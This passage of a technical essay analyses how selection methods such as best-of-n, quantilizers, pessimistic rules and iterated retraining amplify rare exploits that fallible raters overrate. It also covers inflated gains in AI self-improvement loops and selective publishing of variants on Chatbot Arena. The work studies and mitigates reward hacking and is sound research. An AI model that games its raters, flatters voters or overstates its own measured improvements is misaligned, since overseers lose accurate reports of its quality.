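Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, which reproduces the base policy. As λ grows, the rule approaches best-of-n. A developer can draw many candidates and control selection strength through λ. At the best λ, the covariance between score and true quality, with each candidate weighted by its probability of being picked, is zero on average over sets of n candidates.

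If the scores are percentiles and n is large, soft best-of-n makes no output more than about λ times as likely, for any λ above 3 or so. With raw scores, an exploit that scores far above everything else is selected nearly every time it appears, so the limit is n again. Soft best-of-n is also harder to tune than best-of-n, because the one-turn theorem does not cover it and Khalaf and colleagues found that simple estimates of its density were numerically unstable.

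Best-of-Poisson sets the number of candidates to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Its density ratio at percentile u is (1 + μu)·e^(μ(u−1)), which is at most 1 + μ, the average number of candidates. With 16 candidates on average, its mean percentile is 93.8% and its KL divergence is 1.78 nats, both slightly lower than for best-of-16. If the scores are percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for its average score.

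Khalaf and colleagues tested all three rules in two experiments. In one, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as true quality. They built a faulty rater by reversing the order of the top 5, 10, 15 or 20% of summaries. Quality rose and then fell under best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, and HedgeTune located the peaks. Even when the fault affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% with roughly 50 or more candidates. Because they designed the fault themselves, the experiment shows that the method works on such a fault but provides little evidence of how common such faults are.

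The other experiment used trained raters. A reward model based on human preferences supplied the true scores. Small reward models with 44 million parameters learned from 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs. Each then ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In many runs quality rose and then fell, especially with noisy labels or little training data, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ stayed close to the peak as n grew. In some runs quality fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select. In a few runs quality fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n. A developer who increases n and stops at the first decline would miss that later rise.

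### Separating the search from the cap

In best-of-n, n controls both how widely the developer searches and how strongly the developer selects on the score. Let ε again be the rater's root-mean-square error, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and let C be the average density ratio of the better policy that the developer hopes to match. Huang and colleagues show that, leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most C/n + ε√n. As n grows, the first term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second grows because the winner comes from parts of the ranking where the rater's errors matter more.

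With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at about 160 candidates, where it is 0.19. The unavoidable loss for any method, of order ε√C, is only 0.03. In general, no choice of n lets best-of-n close this gap.

Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, gives each output a density ratio of (score − threshold)/β, or zero if the score is below the threshold. The rule works in these steps:

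1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Set the threshold so that the density ratios average 1 across the candidates.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to its density ratio.
4. Return the first one accepted.

The constant β sets the selection strength. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 1/128, the threshold is 0.875 and the density ratio rises linearly from zero at the threshold to 16 at a score of 1. The mean percentile is 95.8%, which lies between those of best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q = 1/16. Increasing N, the number of candidates drawn, makes the procedure follow these density ratios more closely but never raises the highest ratio above 16, so quality cannot fall below a guaranteed level, however large N is.

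Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule had a modest advantage in experiments. They compared it with best-of-8,192 on three sets of problems with four reward models, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, as the base policy. The pessimistic rule had the higher average accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest difference was with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy and the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because they chose the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192.

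They suspect the differences are small because of the type of problem. When every answer is either right or wrong, the ideal policy chooses evenly among the right ones, so its highest density ratio equals its average. In that case, a well-tuned n is already nearly optimal.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n more broadly. They argue that developers usually care about win rate, and they measure the rater's error by how often it misjudges a random pair of outputs. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic rule can do much worse. Because quality can still fall at large n, they also propose picking at random from the top 1/M of N candidates, which approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The approximation lowers win rate by at most 1/N. The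 method's guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, but the developer still has to choose M.

Win rate is a poor objective when the concern is a rare but severe exploit, because a disastrous answer counts as one lost comparison, just as a slightly clumsy one does. In the opening example, L would hardly matter. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that rare outputs with very different true quality barely affect win rate, which is part of why best-of-n does well in their analysis.

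The right strength may also vary by prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses each prompt's candidates to estimate how scores are distributed near the maximum. If high scores are rare, the method selects almost as strongly as best-of-n, and if many candidates score near the maximum, it moves towards the pessimistic rule. The paper reports better results than with fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference tests. But scores alone cannot show whether the high-scoring candidates are good or overrated, so the method depends on the rater's errors following the pattern its theory assumes.

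### Marking down unusual candidates

A different approach still picks the top-scoring candidate but changes how candidates are scored. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for resembling the other candidates. The method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures its average similarity to the rest of the pool, and adds β times that average to the reward model's score. With β = 0 the rule is ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large β it returns the most typical answer.

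They first tried penalizing answers by log probability, as a KL penalty would, but in most cases this did not improve on best-of-n. Probabilities depend heavily on exact wording, so two answers that differ only in a contraction count as different outputs. KL divergence estimates from 128 answers to one question about Broadway actors ranged from 627 to 5,870.

The similarity bonus beat both ordinary best-of-n and choosing the most typical answer in a wide range of settings, as measured by a larger reward model. Jinnai and colleagues point out that lowering n also reduces overoptimization, but gives up some of the improvement. However, their method has its own parameter to tune, β, and its best value ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and the type of prompt.

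In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it has seen, so they subtract its prediction error from the score as a penalty. They consider the rule from Huang and colleagues too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers equally, including the good ones.

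They tested up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, after training the network only on GSM8K questions. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
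| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy in every row and greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. But on the two tests that the network had not been trained for, ignoring the reward model and selecting the most typical answer worked best. Using the reward model therefore lowered accuracy on those tests, and a developer would have gained more by replacing it than by tuning the penalty.

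Both methods return a single winner from n candidates, so the np bound stays the same. They help if exploits look unusual. If an exploit reads like an ordinary answer, such as a fluent false claim in the usual format, they do not penalise it and may rank it above a correct but unusual answer.

### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

The methods so far measure true quality with a trusted score. Choi and colleagues use several people's ratings of the same outputs instead, and forecast the gain before any selection takes place. For weak selection, they derive that quality rises by approximately

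A√d + Bd,

where d is the KL divergence in nats. The coefficient A is √2 times the correlation between score and quality, times the standard deviation of quality. B is a correction that depends on whether quality keeps pace with the score among outputs with extreme scores, and on how lopsided the scores are. The formula has the same shape as the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their results, but here the coefficients come from ratings of unselected outputs.

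If the rater is a person, one person's ratings serve as the score, and the average of the other people's ratings serves as true quality. If the rater is a model, all the human ratings measure quality. Adding a second rating takes little work, since a sample of 300 outputs that already have one rating each needs only 300 more judgements.

To test the forecasts, Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 30% of the outputs in each dataset and predicted the gain on the other 70%, for KL divergences up to 0.10 nats. The units differ between rows of the table.

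| Outputs and rater | Actual gain at 0.10 nats | Average error, A and B | Average error, A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, rated by people | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, rated by GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations, rated by people | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, rated by people | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

These errors are fairly small, but 0.10 nats is very weak selection. A quantilizer at that level discards only the lowest-scoring 10% of outputs. Best-of-2 typically had a KL divergence of 0.17 to 0.19 nats, which is outside the tested range. Of 2,101 best-of-n results with 2 to 64 candidates, only 4 fell inside that range, all of them best-of-2 on data where at least 85% of the outputs shared the top score.

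To stay within the range, a developer could use best-of-2 for a random three quarters of answers and a single draw for the rest. The developer cannot use the forecast to find the peak in quality either. A negative B means the gain is starting to level off, and Choi and colleagues warn against reading it as a prediction of decline. Repeated ratings are therefore more useful for deciding whether to use a rater for selection at all than for choosing between 16 and 64 candidates. A small or uncertain A is a good reason to improve the rater first.

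### Tuning needs a measure that someone trusts

All these methods need some measure of quality beyond the score. HedgeTune needs trusted scores, the pessimistic rules need someone to choose β or λ, and the forecasts treat average human ratings as the truth. A sceptic can object that tuning is impossible without such a measure, and that a developer who has one should use it to select outputs directly.

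The usual reply is that the trusted measure can be too slow for everyday use. If a specialist needs an hour to check an answer, they can't check 16 candidates for every user, but they can check 300 outputs once. This is a good reply for ordinary quality and common flaws. It is weaker when people are misled even after careful checking, because n is then tuned to maximize the wrong thing.

Even with a perfect measure of quality, a developer will probably miss rare exploits, because a sample of 300 outputs is unlikely to contain any. In the opening example, quality would then appear to rise with every added candidate, and HedgeTune would find no peak. A developer therefore needs two limits, one from measured quality and one from an assumed value of Lp, and should use the smaller. The assumed value has to come from a judgement about risk, because a sample of this size can't replace that judgement.

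### Whether a cap costs too much

In its 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, Google DeepMind expects that limiting optimization would reduce performance too much. The opening example suggests the loss is often moderate. Going from 30 candidates to 1,000 raises the gain, before accounting for exploits, from 1.44 to 2.29 standard deviations, but requires about 33 times as much generation.

The objection is much stronger when good answers are rare. If the base policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 can return a solution at most 1.6% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 with a perfect checker would return one 63% of the time. No cap can protect against unknown rare exploits and still let through equally rare successes, because it limits the probability of both in the same way.

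Where a reliable check exists, a developer can avoid much of this loss by capping only the selection that relies on fallible judgement. For a programming task, the developer could run tests on 1,000 attempts and let a reward model choose among at most 16 that pass. The relevant exploit rate is then the rate among passing attempts, which may be higher than the rate among all attempts if the tests are weak. Open-ended advice or research may have no such check, in which case the objection still applies and the main remedy is a stronger base policy.

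Judging a few candidates well may also be a better use of extra effort than generating more. In the opening example, suppose the rater scores each candidate four times with independent noise and the developer averages the scores. With 30 candidates, this takes 120 ratings and raises the gain before exploits from 1.44 to 1.83. A developer who rates each candidate once needs about 124 candidates for the same gain. That takes almost the same number of ratings, but the chance of returning an exploit is 1.2% with 124 candidates, compared with 0.3% with 30.

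Rating more candidates can help more than rating each one repeatedly. With 16 ratings, rating 16 candidates once each gives a gain of 1.25, while rating 4 candidates four times each gives 0.92. Repeated ratings become the better choice once n is large enough that further candidates add little, though averaging them doesn't remove any bias they share. Better evaluation works well alongside a cap because it raises the gain at a given n without raising the np bound.

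## Why a cap on each judgement does not cap the total

A cap of 16 limits each choice to 16 candidates, but developers usually choose more than once. They retrain a model on the winners and select again, let an agent choose at every step of a task, or have a reward model filter the candidates before a person sees them. Even if every stage stays within its cap, the combined selection can be far stronger than the selection at any one stage.

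### Rounds of retraining

Suppose a developer trains a model to write each output exactly as often as best-of-4 would return it, then repeats the process on the trained model with the same rater. After one round, the share of outputs at or below percentile u of the original ranking is u⁴. The next round's winner falls at or below u only if all four of its candidates do, so the share becomes (u⁴)⁴ = u¹⁶. A third round gives u⁶⁴, the same as one round of best-of-64 on the original model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᴹ.

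The table follows an exploit that the original model writes once in 10,000 draws and that wins whenever it is among the candidates.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single n | Sum of each round's KL (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) | Share of outputs with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 64 | 1.91 | 3.17 | 0.64% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.18 | 5.93 | 9.7% |
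| 7 | 16,384 | 4.45 | 8.70 | 81% |

A developer who measures each round against the model it started from gets 0.64 nats every time, but the sum of these figures is lower than the true total. The true total averages the density ratios over the final outputs. These rank higher than the outputs of the earlier rounds, so each earlier round raised their probability more than it raised that of its own outputs on average. With a quantilizer, keeping the top quarter three times keeps the top 1/64, and the three KL figures add up exactly to the total.

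If the training is exact, the density ratio is at most 4 × 4 × 4 for any rater. How close selection gets to that limit depends on whether the rater repeats its errors. If the noise is independent in each round, an output that won the first round by luck has no advantage in the second, but a bias that persists across rounds compounds fully.

### Steps and screening within one task

If an agent picks the better of two continuations at each of ten steps, each choice can at most double the probability of any one continuation. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the ten choices together can make a sequence up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. A plan that the base policy would carry out once in 10,000 attempts could then occur in about one attempt in ten.

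KL divergence is a poor indicator of this. The KL divergences of the successive steps add up to at most 1.93 nats. A single best-of-16 selection has about the same KL divergence, but its highest density ratio is 64 times lower.

Only a sequence that wins at every step can become more likely by the full factor. The probability of a flaw that fits into one step, such as an invented citation, at most doubles at that step, provided earlier choices haven't made it more likely. Step-by-step selection is therefore most dangerous when a harmful plan consists of many steps that each look good to the rater. If the developer instead picks between two complete attempts by the agent, the factor stays at 2. With best-of-12 at every turn, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, the joint factor can reach about 249,000 over five turns.

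The caps also multiply when one rater screens candidates for another. If a reward model passes the top 2 of 64 candidates to a person who picks one, the screening can make an output up to 32 times as likely and the person's choice can at most double that, so the combined cap is 64.

### Training with a moving reference

BOND, which Sessa and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, trains a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n produces from many. They avoid setting a large n directly, partly because sampling becomes too expensive and partly because too large an n leads to overoptimization. Their practical version keeps n at 2 and moves the policy that supplies the candidates, which they call the anchor:

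1. The anchor starts as a copy of the original model.
2. For each prompt, the anchor writes two answers and the model in training writes one.
3. The model learns to imitate the better of the anchor's answers, and it receives a penalty if its own answer scores below both.
4. The anchor's weights move slightly towards the model's, by 2% per update in the main experiment.

Each best-of-2 step therefore starts from a policy that earlier steps have shifted. In a test on summarizing news articles, the score levelled off when training towards a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, soonest for the smallest n, but kept rising when training with a moving anchor. With Gemma 7B, an open language model, KL divergence from the original model grew steadily throughout training. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly ln n − 1 for large n, steady growth corresponds to n doubling at regular intervals.

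The developer need not choose a selection strength in advance, which Sessa and colleagues count as an advantage. For a developer who wants a cap, it is a drawback, because the total selection depends on when training stops. An extra penalty for moving away from the anchor slowed the drift but did not cap it, because the anchor keeps moving too. The trained models also improved on public benchmarks, so at least part of the rise in score reflected real improvement.

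Selection also compounds in ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no explicit n. Each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have already shifted, so a KL penalty limits the total only if it is measured against a fixed model. In the earlier example, with approval from 0 to 1, a penalty strength of 0.36 capped the best policy's density ratio at 16. If the developer then makes that policy the new reference and optimizes again with the same penalty, the ratios multiply. After three rounds, the cap relative to the original model is about 4,000, the same as for one round with a penalty of 0.12.

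Developers often collect new feedback and retrain the reward model between rounds, which can remove errors before they compound. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this in AlpacaFarm and found that overoptimization tended to decrease over successive rounds, although the gains shrank too. Restarting each round from the base policy was robust but left less room to optimize, while runs that started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimization. But a bias shared by the old and new raters would still build up.

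### How much information training takes in

A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so 50,000 choices can convey up to 50,000 bits. Each bit can at most double the probability of a bad result, compared with random judgements. Fourteen bits can multiply that probability by up to 16,384, enough to make a one-in-10,000 exploit the usual output, so a limit based on 50,000 bits gives no protection. Real training changes a model far less than this limit allows, because many judgements repeat one another or concern only one prompt. But a flaw that makes answers more likely to be chosen on every prompt, such as padding, can become a little more common with each judgement.

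Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) makes a similar count for reinforcement learning. In policy-gradient methods, the common kind, the score affects an update only through the advantage, which is how far an answer's score lies above the average. If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about what the score rewards, however large the model is. The article estimates about one bit per answer.

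At one bit per answer, a run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each provides at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million answers and so took in up to 5.3 million bits. Experiments are consistent with these low counts. Training an add-on with 3 million adjustable numbers taught a model mathematics as well as retraining all 8 billion of its own. This shows that a small add-on has enough room for what the model learned, but doesn't measure how many bits that was. Thinking Machines describes the count as an upper bound, since a model that never earns a reward learns nothing.

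These experiments rewarded correct answers, so they provide no evidence about misled raters, but the same arithmetic applies. Although forty kilobytes is tiny compared with the size of a language model, even the 32 bits from a single problem allow a factor of about 4 billion.

### Loops in which a model improves itself

Some AI systems propose changes to their own instructions or code, score each change on a small set of test questions, and keep it if the score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* treats this as repeated selection on noisy scores. In its main experiments, a language model wrote four new versions of its instructions in each of 20 rounds, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher. The scoring was automatic, so most of the error came from which questions happened to be in the set.

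The statistical model splits a candidate's measured gain into its true gain, an error of its own, and an error that all four candidates share because the loop compares them with the same current version. Of the two errors, only the candidate's own affects which of the four wins. Using estimates from a separate pilot, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points for changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions. The actual average was 9.1, though predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

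After the first round, most proposals were worse than the current version, and 4 to 39% improved on it, depending on the setting. In a preregistered study with eight runs in each of four settings, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

The table gives later results with 16 questions, for loops run by a newer model and for GEPA, an existing program that optimizes prompts. In TREC, a model classifies questions by the kind of answer they seek, and in Banking77 it classifies messages from bank customers.

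| Method and starting point | Task | Reported gain (points) | Gain on separate questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, good instructions | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop, good instructions | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence instructions | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, one-sentence instructions | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, its own best earlier result | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, its own best earlier result | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

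The researchers also tested stricter rules for accepting a change. Requiring a statistically significant improvement, with 16 questions, lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with a small model and 12.3 with a larger one. A rule based on the pilot's estimates of how often changes help ended 2.1 points (±1.1) below simple keep-if-better. Choosing the winner on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points (±1.2) below. Calibrated thresholds helped with isolated decisions on fresh questions, mainly because fewer changes were accepted, but no rule they tested beat keep-if-better over whole runs.

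One possible reason is that reusing a set of questions already makes the loop stricter. A version that won partly by luck has an inflated score, and later candidates have to beat that score. This would also explain why inflation from luck grew slowly, reaching 13.6 points after 11 to 20 rounds with 16 questions, only about 1.5 times the overstatement in the first round. The experiments did not isolate this mechanism. Having to beat an inflated score does not limit the effect of a rater's bias in the same way, because a new candidate with the same flaw gets the same undeserved credit.

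A larger set of questions made the reports more accurate in every setting, and on TREC it also raised the loops' real gains. A remedy that needs fewer evaluations is to set aside 64 questions and use them only to compare the first version with the last. This comparison takes about a tenth as many evaluations as a 16-question loop, removes the average bias from the reported gain, and cuts its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

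### Public votes on private variants

Chatbot Arena ranks models by its users' votes and lets developers test models privately before a release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many variants and published only the best. In early 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4 (43 including the site's separate ranking for image tasks) and 10 from Google. The paper's NeurIPS version adds that the developer with 27 variants published one model, which took second place. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

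The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from simulations, about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 for 20. They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the uncertainty ranges of the identical copies overlapped, and that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary choice of variance. Its own simulation put the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and it expects the gain to fade as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, distinguishes picking a variant that got lucky from picking one that voters really prefer, and describes picking the preferred one as part of a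 benchmark's job.

Both sides' figures fit the same formula. The best of 50 identical variants scores about 2.2 standard errors too high on average, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. The identical copies had ranges of roughly ±20 points. If those are 95% ranges, the standard error was about 10, and the best of 27 such copies would score about 20 points too high. The two estimates differ mostly because of how many votes each variant receives.

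Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a preference that voters share. If voters favour confident or flattering answers, the best of 27 variants will tend to be one that exploits this, and it will keep its lead when the same public votes again. LMArena's argument that any sizeable gain must come from real improvement holds only if voters' preferences and quality are the same thing.

Singh and colleagues propose that the site permanently publish every score and limit private variants, for example to three at a time per developer. A limit on simultaneous tests doesn't limit the total, since a developer could still test 27 variants in nine batches of three. Publishing every score would help more, because readers could see how many attempts lay behind the best one. Testing more variants also lets a developer collect more prompts, which it can train on. The share of the site's prompts that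 Cohere could collect rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated April 30, applies a preliminary mark to any model that the site tested anonymously before release. Neither that policy nor its later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets a fixed number of variants.

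### Limiting what each attempt reveals

Organizers can also allow unlimited attempts and reveal less about each one. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed such a rule for machine-learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a hidden test set. The Ladder reveals a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

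In their attack on ordinary leaderboards, a team submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that scored above one half, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 submissions, the best single submission would score about 52.6% and the majority vote about 61%, although the vote's accuracy on new questions is still 50%. The vote uses the scores of all the submissions, so counting only the winner as selected understates how much selection can inflate the result.

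The Ladder's guarantee comes from counting the bits its replies can reveal. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.05, the best score can improve only about 20 times, and every other reply repeats what the team already knows. By Blum and Hardt's formula, the replies to 1,000 submissions then reveal at most about 358 bits, and the replies to a million reveal at most about 578. An ordinary leaderboard that shows each exact score could reveal nearly 12 bits per submission, or about 12,000 for 1,000 submissions. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the error under the attack on an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

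A version of the Ladder that sets its own margin showed only a small bias in a simulated attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, because the competition had little overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to check for clear improvements are following something like the Ladder. The self-improvement loops worked in much the same way but without a margin, which may be another reason their inflation grew slowly.

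However, the limit applies to each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds M accounts, the organizer needs about M times as much test data to keep the same accuracy. Blum and Hardt offer a stricter version that applies the rule to each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, so extra accounts don't help.

The Ladder protects the accuracy of the best reported score, which is a narrower aim than finding good candidates. A margin can reject small real improvements, as the stricter acceptance rules did in the loops. It also does not correct bias in the scores.

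### Counting the total

Any calculation of a total budget must multiply the caps of all the stages, starting from one fixed policy. Counting doublings is easier because they can be added across stages. The table gives an example that assumes exact retraining and distinct outputs.

| Stage | Highest density ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of retraining on best-of-4 winners | 16 | 4 |
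| Three steps, with a choice between two continuations at each | 8 | 3 |
| A reward model passes 2 of 16 finished outputs to a person, who picks one | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 2,048 | 11 |

An exploit that the original model writes once in 10,000 draws could, after 11 doublings, make up as much as 20% of the final outputs. The person's choices account for only one of those doublings. A developer who measured from the retrained model instead of the original would count only seven doublings and underestimate the total increase by a factor of 16. Developers should count doublings from a fixed policy whose exploit rate they have measured or are willing to assume.

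For reinforcement learning with thousands of updates, multiplying the caps gives a number too large to be useful, so the developer has to measure the change instead. The developer can take an output from the trained model and divide its probability under that model by its probability under the original model. This can reveal an output that has become common, but probably not exploits that are still rare. The developer also has to count different wordings of the same claim together.

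Restarting each round from the fixed policy limits the total selection strength only if the new training data excludes the winners of earlier rounds. If the model learns to imitate those winners, the earlier selection still adds to the total.
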